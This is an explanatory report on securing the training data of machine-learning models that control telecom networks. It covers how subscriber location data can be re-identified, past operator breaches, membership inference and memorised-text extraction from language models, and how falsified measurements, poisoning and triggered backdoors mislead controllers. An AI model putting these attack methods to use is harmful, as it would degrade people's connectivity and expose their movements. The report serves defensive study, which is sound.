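# Securing the training data of AI that runs telecom networks: data exposure and data poisoning

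## How does an operator's data become a model that controls the network?

A mobile network constantly produces data about itself and its users. Phones report how strong a signal they receive, base stations count traffic and errors, and central systems log each call, message or data session. Each log entry, known as a call detail record (CDR), shows who used the network, when, for how long and through which cell. Operators use all this data to train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from past examples. Some models forecast traffic. Others choose which cell serves a phone, divide radio capacity among customers, or switch equipment off in quiet hours to save power.

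Gathering the data creates two security problems. One is exposure, because records of where subscribers go and whom they contact can leak. The other is data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data to make the resulting model perform worse or behave as they want. These models issue commands to network equipment or advise the systems that do, so a poisoned model can leave people with a poor connection or none.

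### The network, and where models run in it

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and their control software. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the link between users' devices and the core network. The core network is the set of central systems that authenticate subscribers, track where they are attached and route their traffic. In older designs, the hardware, the software and the protocol between a base station's parts belonged to one manufacturer, so an operator was more or less stuck with its vendor. Open RAN (O-RAN), which dates from 2018, splits the base station into units from different vendors and connects them through open interfaces. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes the specifications.

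Open RAN also adds a platform for control applications, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), where most of the models discussed here would run. The RIC has two versions. The near-real-time controller acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. The non-real-time controller works over longer periods and hosts rApps. In practice, an rApp acts at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Outside companies can write both xApps and rApps.

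xApps and rApps use different data. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, explain that an xApp works mostly from fresh measurements, which base stations send over a link called the E2 interface. The xApp sends its commands back over the same link. An rApp uses a wider range of data, made up of network-wide history, fault and configuration records, and data from outside the RAN. It can send policies to the xApps and manage the training of their models. Researchers have also proposed a faster class of application that would run on the base station and act in under 10 milliseconds.

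In the core, the equivalent is the network data analytics function (NWDAF), specified by 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them to produce predictions. An operator can put both in one installation or in separate ones, but if they are separate, it has to send the finished model from one to the other. The NWDAF collects its data from other core functions, from the operator's maintenance systems and from application servers, some of which belong to outside companies.

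Unlike an xApp, the NWDAF mainly supplies information that other network functions use to make decisions. Taksande and colleagues give service quality as an example. Under earlier releases of the standard, the core's policy function chose quality settings for a data session, checked them against the customer's requirements and adjusted them, often several times. In Release 19, it can request predicted settings from the NWDAF instead. Release 19 also adds predictions of abnormal surges in signalling traffic, which other functions can use to protect themselves. A wrong prediction therefore affects the customer indirectly, through the function that relies on it.

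### One measurement, from phone to command

Suppose a phone's download has slowed down. The phone measures the signal from its own cell and neighbouring ones and reports the values to the base station. The base station adds its own measurements, such as throughput, delay and how much radio capacity the phone is using. These measurements are called key performance indicators (KPIs); O-RAN documents also call them key performance measurements (KPMs). An xApp subscribed to them receives the report over the E2 interface and can respond within a second.

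The measurement is also used later as training data. Operators keep historical performance data in the management platform that contains the non-real-time controller. Mayhoub and colleagues note that this platform has a view of the whole network, so it is the usual place to train models before deploying them to either controller or to the base stations. Storage is less tidy in practice. In Analysys Mason's *Telecoms operators push ahead with building data foundations for AI*, 58% of surveyed operators said they had fully deployed one or two data platforms, and many were still evaluating more.

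Someone then has to clean the data by filling gaps, dropping duplicates, and reconciling the names and units that different vendors use. Operators find this hard. Ahmed Hafez, a Deutsche Telekom executive, complained in September 2026 that network data has no common language or context and that even humans can hardly understand it (Le Maistre, 2026, *Data translation a massive hurdle for AI-native telcos, says DT's Hafez*). O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments* (2026) adds that operators are increasingly turning to synthetic data and digital twins (simulated copies of a network) to train and test their models because their data is fragmented.

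*Telco AI Readiness Index* (Yigit, Attwood and Gabriel, 2026) reports a survey of 50 large operators that the consultancy Analysys Mason ran between March and May 2026, in partnership with the computer maker Dell. Operators rated eight aspects of their own data work from 1 to 5. Preparing and curating data for models did worst, with 62% giving themselves a 1 or a 2, and data security did best, with 70% choosing a 4 or a 5. These are self-assessments. An operator may protect its data well against theft and still have trouble finding a false record in it, because genuine records from different vendors already disagree.

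For many models the cleaned data also need labels, the right answers from which the model learns. If a model forecasts traffic an hour ahead, the label for its nine o'clock data is the traffic that the network measured at ten. This avoids labelling by hand, but it also means that the label comes from the same reporting chain as the input. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on the network's own measurements. The model tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward, which is typically calculated from measured network performance.

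After training, the operator tests the model and deploys it, for example as part of an xApp. The model takes the slow phone's next report as input and outputs a command, which goes over the E2 interface to the base station. The base station then moves the phone to another cell or gives it more capacity. The phone and the base station measure the result and report again, which closes the control loop. The operator adds the new measurements to the stored data it will use to retrain the model.

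### What operators have put into service

Four control tasks come up again and again:

- **Traffic steering** decides which cell serves a phone, when to hand it over to another, and which frequency bands it uses.
- **Slicing** divides one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own guarantees of speed or delay, and shifts capacity between them to keep the guarantees.
- **Energy saving** puts carriers or whole cells to sleep when there is little traffic.
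- **Traffic forecasting** issues no commands itself but feeds the other tasks.

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) finds that all the near-real-time use cases it takes from the O-RAN Alliance depend on KPI reports. These include shaping the beams of large antenna arrays and managing users' experience of particular applications, such as virtual reality.

Operators have so far left some of this work to models, but unevenly. Yigit and colleagues conclude that most operators have yet to scale AI in the network. Energy saving is among the more established uses, with 29% using AI for energy management in the RAN. Only 4% (two of the 50 operators sampled) had deployed AI to improve network optimisation and performance, a broad goal that would include traffic steering and the forecasts behind it. Another 24% (twelve operators) were running trials.

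The clearest cases of commercial control involve rApps. In July 2025, AT&T began using an outside developer's rApp to change its live network. Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* presents this as a sign of the technology's maturity. Ericsson says AT&T is also moving its older automation onto a non-real-time controller. In *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) quote an engineer at a large North American operator whose rApps run around the clock. When a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, without human approval. Ericsson commissioned the report and sells a platform for rApps, so it has an interest in promoting such examples. In the same report's survey, however, 58% of operators were at only "partial autonomy", the second level of the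 industry's scale.

A different group of models runs inside the base stations' own software. AT&T and Verizon have reported better throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from such features (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). The Australian operator Optus reports live-network gains with Ericsson in link adaptation, which matches the way a signal is encoded to current radio conditions, but SK Telecom cautions that extending such features across several vendors' equipment remains difficult (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*). IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* puts the scale at about 60,000 base stations or nodes. It also notes that published gains differ, with Ericsson's technology chief citing 20–25% and a trade publication reporting around 10%. In September 2026, Orange was still at the trial stage, preparing to test Nokia's platform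 in its live network (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*).

In November 2026, 46 providers were selling 106 offerings based on network slicing, up from 65 offerings a year earlier, according to an Ericsson count reported by IEEE Techblog. The count is weak evidence that operators use AI to manage slices, because they can sell a slice without having a model manage it. But the O-RAN Alliance lists quality assurance for slicing among the jobs to which operators already apply AI, along with finding anomalies and tracing faults to their cause.

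Deployment of the near-real-time controller has lagged. Rao, Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Near-real-time RIC*, found that 31% of 35 operators planned to deploy one by 2023 and another 31% by 2026, and warned that these dates might prove optimistic. Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel (2026), in *Open Network Index*, reported that 72% of operators expected to put AI in this controller, but only 34% had deployed any form of Open RAN, and 8% had a version that mixes vendors. In research, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, had to build on a testbed, and note that few published works measure a model running inside such a controller. This limited deployment and testing matters when interpreting the attack experiments, because many of them target xApps, the applications that run on this controller.

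The NWDAF is part of the 5G core, so it would run in a standalone 5G network, one with its own 5G core. IEEE Techblog reports that almost 100 of 390 commercial 5G operators have launched such a network. About three quarters therefore don't have one.

*SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) cites a market-research forecast that spending on these controllers, their management platforms and their applications will grow by 40% a year through 2030. Operators are also deploying AI agents that analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, but letting the agents carry out their own decisions remains a longer-term ambition (Pearce, *Autonomous networks are one thing*, 2026).

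### How a false number moves capacity

Alimohammadi and colleagues offer a toy example that shows how tightly a command can depend on a measurement. A base station hands out capacity in physical resource blocks, each of them a piece of the frequency band for a short time. Suppose an xApp assigns a phone one block for every *X* Mbps of its combined upload and download throughput. If measured throughput falls short of the expected level, the xApp makes up the difference:

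extra blocks = (expected throughput − reported throughput) / *X*

If *X* is 2 and the phone is due 20 Mbps and receives 20, the xApp should change nothing. But if someone alters the report to read 14, the xApp computes a shortfall of 6 Mbps and grants three more blocks. Every 2 Mbps of error in the report moves one block, whatever the true state of the connection, and if the cell is already full, the blocks have to come from other phones. Each repeat of the false report adds three more blocks, until the phone reaches whatever cap the operator has set.

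The xApp also takes blocks back when it detects that a phone uses fewer than it has. Our phone does not need the three extra blocks and leaves them idle, so the xApp would soon reclaim them if the usage count were accurate. To keep them allocated, the attacker would have to falsify that count as well. Taking capacity away is easier, because one understated usage figure is enough to strip blocks from a phone that needs them. Alimohammadi and colleagues single out this attack as a danger to high-priority services.

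### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attack can damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the model without authorisation. Availability means that the service works when people need it. A leaked location trace is a loss of confidentiality, and the false 14 Mbps is a loss of integrity. Integrity failures can also cause availability failures. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe a case in which false measurements lead a controller to switch off a group of cells to save energy, disconnecting many phones.

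In the toy rule, a programmer set *X*. A trained model would instead estimate a block's throughput from past records, which would give an attacker another point of attack.

**Data poisoning** takes place before or during training. Suppose accurate records show about 2 Mbps per block, but someone alters enough of them that the model learns 1 Mbps. When a phone is 6 Mbps short, the model now grants six blocks instead of three. It will make the same mistake for every phone, even when its inputs are accurate, until the operator retrains it on better data.

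**Evasion** takes place after training. The attacker feeds a sound model a false input, like the 14 Mbps, and gets a wrong decision. The attack doesn't change the model, so the wrong decisions end when the false inputs stop.

A **backdoor** enters during training, as other poisoning does, but has no effect until the attacker activates it with a trigger, a particular combination of readings in the model's input. The model grants three blocks for a 6 Mbps shortfall in every routine test, but thirty when the trigger appears. A test set without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

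Published work does not always follow the definitions above. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their attack "KPI poisoning", but they study false reports that reach a controller already in operation. If a trained model takes those reports as input, the attack is evasion under these definitions. "KPI falsification" is a more neutral term for sending a controller false measurements because it does not specify what happens to them afterwards.

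Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its learned parameters, and can calculate which small change to the input will do the most harm. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the type of model and the measurements it takes as input, and may train a stand-in on similar data to test attacks. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box experiment therefore measures something close to the worst case, and its results apply to an outsider only if the outsider could plausibly have learned that much.

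Attacks on these networks can't be sorted cleanly by timing, because KPIs serve as both live data and training data. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that tampering with KPIs can harm an application in training as well as in use. The false 14 Mbps misleads the xApp at once, which is evasion. The same record then goes into storage, and unless somebody removes it, the next training run will use it as historical data, so the one false record also poisons the next model.

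Deleting the false record later may not be enough, either. During the attack, three blocks went to the wrong phone and other phones in the cell slowed down. Their accurate reports of the slowdown would remain in the store.

The time between evasion and poisoning depends on how often the operator retrains the model. An operator that retrains yearly has months to find the bad records. Reinforcement learning, which Kirana and colleagues describe as the preferred method in O-RAN, can reduce that time to almost nothing. If the model keeps learning in service, a single false measurement can affect one decision and, a moment later, become training data that affects the next.

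## What can leak when an operator gathers data for training?

An operator that stores measurements for the next training run also builds up a history of what its subscribers did. How much that history reveals depends on the model being trained. A traffic forecaster can learn from the number of phones in each cell, but a traffic-steering model needs measurements from individual phones, and an assistant for call-centre staff needs transcripts of customers' calls.

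In *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN*, Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues (2026), engineers from Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, surveyed the radio-side inputs for the O-RAN Alliance's research group. These include phones' positions and speeds, radio measurements, troubleshooting logs, alarms and reports of dropped links. They note that the radio access network (RAN) doesn't typically store subscribers' identities, which the core network handles. An operator that trains on data from both combines those identities with the radio data.

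| Data | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Call detail records | Whom a subscriber contacts and how often; with cell identifiers, roughly where they were |
| Location traces | Home, workplace, daily routine and overnight stays |
| Device and SIM identifiers | Which records in different systems belong to the same phone |
| KPIs for individual phones | With the cell and the time added, movements and patterns of app use |
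| Network topology and settings | Which sites carry the most traffic and which lack a backup route |
| Fault tickets and alarms | Weak points that nobody has repaired yet, and sometimes passwords |
| Call transcripts | Addresses, payment problems, and whatever else a customer mentions |

Of these, location data reveals the most about subscribers. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) cites earlier research that used such data to predict people's income, sleeping hours and friendships.

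Topology, fault tickets and old KPIs contain little information about any customer, but they are useful to someone planning an attack on the network. Past readings show which values look normal, so an attacker can imitate them in false reports. An outsider can also use these readings to train a stand-in for the operator's model, and so become the grey-box attacker described earlier.

### What pooling adds

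Operators would hold most of these records anyway, to bill customers and repair faults, but training creates more copies. For example, an engineer might export a year of call records to a cloud workspace, clean them, and split them into a training set and a test set. This produces several copies, and the billing system's access rules don't automatically apply to any of them.

Training also gives operators a reason to keep data longer. A billing dispute may need a few months of records, but a model that predicts the Christmas peak needs records from several years.

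Adharapurapu and colleagues trace two routes by which data could reach outside companies through an authorised application. In one, an xApp receives measurements over the E2 interface and passes them to an external server. In the other, an rApp sends location or other supplementary data to a third party's cloud analytics service, which may store it for years. Encrypting the connection doesn't help in either case, because the application is entitled to read what it receives. The near-real-time controller also supplies analytics, including phones' positions, to other systems through its Y1 interface. It has no advance information about these recipients and relies on a separate server to verify them, so one wrong setting on that server could expose the data to the wrong party.

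The least visible effect of gathering data is that records can be joined. A base station's log may identify a phone only by a temporary code, while the core network's log may hold the subscriber's number, the cell and the time. Anyone with both logs can match them on cell and time and attach the number to the radio measurements. Even without the core network's log, training a model on individual behaviour usually requires linking each phone's records from one day to the next. The operator therefore replaces the subscriber's number with a random code that stays the same over time, which links scattered readings into a trace of one person's movements.

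### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a city has 1,000 cells and one million subscribers spread evenly among them, and the operator has replaced every phone number with a random code. Someone who obtains the data knows that a colleague was at the office at 9 a.m. About 1,000 phones were in the office's cell at that hour, so the colleague's code is one of about 1,000.

People who work in the same district often share train lines and suburbs, so a second sighting narrows the 1,000 remaining candidates less than it would if people moved independently. With independent movement, only one in 1,000 of them would also be in any particular cell at 7 p.m., which would be almost enough to identify the subscriber. If each further sighting instead rules out only nine in ten of the remaining candidates, the second leaves 100, the third leaves 10 and the fourth leaves one. So few sightings are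 needed because each one multiplies the number of possible combinations of cells by 1,000. Four sightings allow a trillion combinations, or a million for every subscriber.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobility data on 1.5 million people, with times recorded to the nearest hour and places to the nearest antenna. Four time-and-place points were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the 1/10 power of the resolution. At that rate, data ten times coarser keeps 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of its uniqueness.

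The share of people who can be singled out varies with how they use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of the population in Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to nearly 80%. Many phone numbers there were used for few calls, which left few points to match.

Four points may single out most people even in a dataset covering a whole country. A more serious objection is that everyone might match someone else in a dataset that large. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the effect of scale on three months of call detail records from one million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, and two points singled out 69%. The researchers then built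 a statistical model from the rhythm of calls over the week, how often people visit each of their usual places, how active users are, and the layout of the antennas. The model predicted that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million.

That prediction extrapolates to sixty times the data Farzanehfar and colleagues had, so they also derived a floor. They proved that the curve flattens as a dataset grows, provided that individual traces are independent, so a straight line extended from the last measured stretch must lie below the curve. For 60 million people, the floor is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The true value for any given country could therefore be well below the predicted 93%. But El Emam's method assumes that everybody is either unique or has exactly one double, and it did badly where Farzanehfar and colleagues could check it. For two points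 and a million people, it predicted 30%, while the measured figure was about 70%.

To identify someone whose record is unique in the dataset, an attacker must get the four points from another source, such as geotagged posts or having watched the person make a call. An employer, a spouse or a stalker already has them. Home and work addresses alone may be enough to identify some people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research in which the two most visited towers could identify up to 35% of a network's users.

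### Recovering paths from head counts

Individual paths can leak even if an operator keeps only totals, such as 412 phones in one cell at 8:30. Traffic forecasting can work from such totals, which contain no codes or individual traces, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) rebuilt individual paths from them in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*.

Researchers started with two sets of real location traces from a Chinese city with over 8,000 base stations. One set came from a mobile operator and covered 100,000 users for a week. The other came from a phone app and covered 15,500 users for two weeks. They reduced both to the number of users at each tower in each half hour, then tried to reconstruct the individual traces from those counts.

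The method relies on people being predictable. At night it assumes that everyone stays put, and links each person to the nearest available place in the next half hour. By day it assumes that people keep moving as they were:

expected next position = current position + (current position − previous position)

A standard matching algorithm then assigns everyone to the places in the next count to minimize the total distance between expected and assigned positions. This yields a set of one-day paths. The last step joins Monday's paths to Tuesday's by pairing those that visit the same towers equally often.

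The recovered paths placed users at the right tower 73% of the time in the operator's data and 91% in the app's. Over 95% of the recovered paths could be uniquely identified by their two most visited places. Merging towers into districts raised the accuracy to 89% for the operator's data, since a person's district is easier to guess than their tower. It also cut the share of unique paths to 62%, which made the paths harder to link to a person.

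There are good reasons to think these accuracy figures are too high. In the paper's test of scale, accuracy fell from 99% with 1,000 users to around 50% with 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with 73% for an operator dataset that also had 100,000 users. The preparation of the data probably raised the attack's measured accuracy too. A week has 336 half hours, but the operator's users averaged only 261 records each, so for the average user at least a fifth of the half hours had no record. Xu and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between known positions, which is the kind of movement the attack's daytime step predicts.

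D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack because the original data were private and the original paper gave few details of the code. On public data from about 40 people in Beijing, the original method reached 41% at best, and an improved version reached 54%. On 197 taxis in Porto, the improved version reached only 32%. They concluded that the first figures were overstated but the leak was real. Their samples were tiny, and taxis don't commute, so their percentages are no better a guide to an operator's data than the original ones. Their account of what the method requires is more useful. The totals must cover exactly the same people in every time slot. Phones on a live network switch off and leave the city, which should make the attack harder.

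Head counts are therefore much safer than traces, but they are not always anonymous. Fine-grained counts of a small, fixed group, such as the devices on one company's network slice, are the most at risk.

### What has leaked so far

AT&T's 2024 breach is the closest real case to a leak from a pooled analytics store. In April 2024, intruders copied call and text records from the company's workspace on Snowflake's cloud platform. AT&T dated the copying to between 14 and 25 April in a regulatory filing quoted by JD Supra. The records covered nearly all its mobile customers, roughly 110 million people according to Krebs on Security (2024). Krebs also reported that only a username and password protected the database.

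AT&T (2024) said that most of the records dated from May to October 2022. They showed which numbers each customer had called or texted and, for some, the cell sites involved. They didn't include names, the content of calls or the time of each call. Without times, a thief couldn't run the four-point test on them. But a phone number is easy to match to a name, and a U.S. Senate (2024) letter to the company warned that criminals, spies and stalkers could use the records to reconstruct customers' contacts and activities over several months. The main batch was about a year and a half old when the intruders took it. If AT&T had deleted those records from the workspace after a year, the intruders would have found almost nothing to copy.

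Intruders at South Korea's SK Telecom took data from a more sensitive system, the home subscriber server, which is the core system that authenticates phones. They were active in the company's network from August 2021 until April 2025. The Korea Times (2025) reported 33 types of malware and a loss of 9.82 gigabytes, including about 26.96 million records of the permanent identifiers on SIM cards. The stolen data also included the secret keys used to authenticate SIM cards. USFK, the US military command in South Korea, warned its community that criminals could use these keys to clone a SIM and intercept the codes that banks send by text. Investigators blamed poor password management, missing encryption and earlier incidents that the company hadn't dealt with, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025). The privacy regulator fined the company 134.8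 billion won, about $97 million.

Its rival KT leaked data through its radio network. PIPC (2026), the same regulator, found that hackers had copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells, which are small base stations for homes and offices, and used them to connect rogue ones. KT had made the credentials valid for ten years. For nearly a year, the rogue femtocells could reach KT's internal network and intercept traffic from phones connected to them. The breach exposed the phone numbers and device identifiers of 16,647 subscribers, 368 of whom suffered fraudulent payments.

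The case known as Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to China, was espionage. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had entered several telecom companies' networks and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Call records are useful both for spying and for training models because they show patterns of behaviour without anyone having to listen to a call.

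None of these four cases is known to have involved a training pipeline. AT&T's is the closest, because analysts work in the kind of cloud workspace that held its old call records, but AT&T didn't mention model training in its statement. An operator would have no reason to include keys like those stolen from SK Telecom in its training data, because they have no use in training.

Telus Digital, part of the Canadian operator Telus, runs call centres and AI chatbots for other companies. In March 2026 it confirmed a breach after a criminal group, ShinyHunters, claimed to have taken a petabyte of data. The company said the intruders had reached a limited number of its systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that samples the group gave to Reuters included call-centre recordings. According to MobileSyrup, the call records listed both phone numbers and the time, duration and quality of each call. BeyondMachines,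 apparently relying on the group's own account, says the intruders found login secrets in stolen support tickets and used them to get into a large Telus data store on Google's BigQuery. Nobody has confirmed that Telus was using the recordings and call records to train AI, though the two stored together would make a good training set.

The other case certainly exposed an AI product's data, but on a much smaller scale. LG Uplus sells a call assistant that summarises customers' phone calls. The Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure* reports that a configuration error in December 2025 showed 101 users the summaries of 36 other customers' calls, along with the time of each call and the other party's number. LG Uplus had promoted the assistant as running on the phone, but kept the summaries on a server for six months so that customers could recover them after reinstalling the app.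 The error was in the service's temporary storage and did not involve the model.

Two leaks in autumn 2026 show how much a single data store can hold, though neither involved AI. *Huge European telecom leak exposes Swedbank, SEB, airBaltic* (Petkauskas, 2026) reported an open database at CSCTelecom, which delivers text messages for businesses in the Baltic region. The database held about 125 million texts, including bank codes and medical messages. The texts went back to October 2022, according to Telecompaper's *CSCTelecom leak may affect 125 mln text messages from Latvian branch database*. A bank code expires within minutes, so there was little reason to keep one for four years. In Singapore, a breach at the operator M1 on 30 October exposed customers' names, identity card details and addresses (Quek, 2026, *M1 hit by data breach on Oct 30, customer data exposed*).

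### What a finished model can leak

A model retains some of what it learned from its training data even after the data is deleted. Adharapurapu and colleagues describe a model trained on one company's data and then passed to another company that the first doesn't trust. The recipient never sees the training records, but it can query the model as often as it likes. The researchers rank leaks through models, together with careless or malicious third-party applications, among the most significant privacy threats in Open RAN. That ranking is an expert judgement, and the experiments behind it come almost entirely from other fields.

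**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It is possible because models tend to predict more accurately on records they were trained on. Suppose a model predicts a phone's throughput with a typical error of 1 Mbps on its training records and 3 Mbps on new ones. An attacker who has a subscriber's record and sees the model predict it almost perfectly can guess that it was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) trained imitation models to learn what this difference looks like. With shopping records, their guesses were right 94% of the time against a model built with Google's service and 74% against one built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

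Those models had trained on only 10,000 records each, and a model is more likely to learn individual examples when its training set is small. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found less leakage in much bigger models. Its attacks scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A traffic forecaster that learns from cell totals should leak even less about any one person. But a model that an operator tunes on a few thousand premium customers is closer to the small models of 2017.

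Revealing that someone's record was in the training data also matters only if its presence there says something about them. A phone's presence in a big operator's steering data shows only that its owner is a customer. Finding it among the confirmed cases used to train a fraud detector is far worse, because that links its owner to a confirmed fraud case. The closest telecom evidence concerns published statistics. D'Silva and colleagues cite several studies that inferred whether a person was counted in aggregate location data, the most recent without prior knowledge of the person's movements.

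**Model inversion** works backwards from a model's outputs to the inputs that would produce them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) started with a person's name and adjusted an image until a face-recognition model identified it as that person with high confidence, which produced a recognisable face. The attack worked because each of the model's categories was one person. A steering model's categories are more like "move this phone" and "leave it", so inverting it would produce a description of a typical phone at the edge of a cell. The risk is greater in a model that recognises individual devices by their radio behaviour, for instance to catch impostors.

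**Memorised text** is the main concern for language models trained on tickets or transcripts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-2, an early model, could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. The problem persisted as models grew. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but had not memorised most of the books tested.

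A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, as a famous book does. It is therefore more likely to memorise a default password that engineers paste into hundreds of fault tickets than a customer's complaint that appears once. If BeyondMachines' account of the Telus breach is right, support tickets do contain working credentials, and a model trained on such tickets could repeat them to anyone who can prompt it.

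### Ways to reduce the exposure, and their costs

Most of the breaches above had ordinary causes: a missing second login step, unencrypted data, and credentials that lasted ten years. Fixing these costs little compared with the techniques below, which address the remaining risks of authorised recipients learning too much and models leaking their training data.

**Minimisation** means collecting less data and deleting it sooner. A forecaster can train on hourly totals, and a steering model often doesn't need a stable code for each phone. The operator gives up some accuracy on rare events, because a short history contains few or none of them. Security records are an exception and need to be kept longer. Malware infected 38 of KT's servers, but the PIPC couldn't establish what had happened to the personal data on them because the relevant network logs were unavailable. KT had deliberately deleted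 logs from ten servers, but too short a retention limit would have had the same effect.

**Differential privacy** adds random noise to a published result, or to the training of a model, so that no single record can change the outcome much. Adharapurapu and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *K* has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one element, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

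Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

An attacker might think there is an even chance that a subscriber is in the data. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so however they analyze the output, their odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 73%. The maximum is about 52% with ε = 0.1 and over 99% with ε = 5, so an ε of 5 barely limits the attacker.

The ε values of successive releases add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 give a total of 1, so an operator that retrains every night on the same people's data quickly reaches its limit. The protection also depends on what counts as one element. The users in Xu and colleagues' operator data averaged 261 records a week. If ε = 0.1 protects each record separately, the guarantee for an average user's whole week is only ε = 26.1, which corresponds to a factor of e^26.1, or more than 200 billion.

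Protecting all of a person's records takes more noise. Suppose an operator publishes the number of phones in each cell for each hour of a day, and each person counts in one cell per hour. Adding or removing one person changes up to 24 of the totals by one. To guarantee ε = 1 for the whole day, the usual method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise with an average size of 24 phones to every total. That is an error of about 5% in a city-centre cell with 500 phones, but it makes the total meaningless in a village cell with five phones at 3 a.m. An energy-saving model has to find these nearly empty cells. Counting in four-hour blocks, with each person in one cell per block, would cut the average noise to 6 phones, but the totals would no longer show which hour was quiet.

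Adharapurapu and colleagues expect noise to make predictions less accurate and to cause more false alarms in models that detect anomalies. They advise adding it to a model's updates during training instead of to the raw data, ideally combined with federated learning, in which each site keeps its own records. Adding noise to the updates generally reduces accuracy less for a given level of privacy, but it slows training because the software has to limit each example's influence separately. Nobody has settled which values of ε Open RAN should use, and the researchers leave that to standards bodies and industry groups.

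**Synthetic data** are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. How well they protect subscribers depends on how they are made. A simulator built from radio physics and street maps contains no subscriber data, but it misses the quirks of a live network. A generator trained on real traces captures more of those quirks, but it can also memorise traces and reproduce real subscribers' movements in its output. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this, but loses the rare patterns that made the real data worth imitating.

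**Encrypted computation** lets an outside company work on data that it can't read. With homomorphic encryption, the operator encrypts its measurements and the company does arithmetic on the encrypted values. The operator then decrypts the result, which is the same as the original data would have given, or nearly the same in the versions that suit machine learning. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any number of operations, but Adharapurapu and colleagues estimate that it makes data 100 to 10,000 times larger, or more. Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted values, and clearing that noise takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while an xApp has at most one second for its whole decision.

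A limited version skips that step and runs 100 to 1,000 times faster, but the designer must fix the number of successive multiplications in advance. It could suit an rApp that works over minutes or hours. Both versions require changes to the model, because the encryption can't directly handle some of the functions that neural networks use. The approximations that replace these functions may reduce accuracy.

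Secure multi-party computation is an alternative for operators that share equipment. It lets several parties compute a joint result, such as a map of interference, without showing one another their inputs. It requires heavy communication between them, and Adharapurapu and colleagues doubt that a single operator could easily justify it, except when it wants to split sensitive work among several cloud providers.

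**Protected hardware**, or a trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor where data stay hidden even from whoever runs the machine. It is much faster than homomorphic encryption because the processor works on unencrypted data there. But the operator has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to spy on these areas from outside, for example by timing their use of memory.

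Encryption and sealed hardware protect data while a computation runs, but if the operator then hands over a trained model, the recipient can still test whether a particular record was in the training data or extract memorised text. Adharapurapu and colleagues make this point about multi-party computation and recommend adding differential privacy or restricting access to the model. An operator that wants protection at both stages therefore needs more computing time and loses some accuracy.

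## Who is able to put false data into the pipeline?

To falsify an operator's data, an attacker has to write to the data store or control something that sends data to it, whereas stealing the data only requires reading it. Every phone on a mobile network reports measurements, so every subscriber has a limited ability to send false data.

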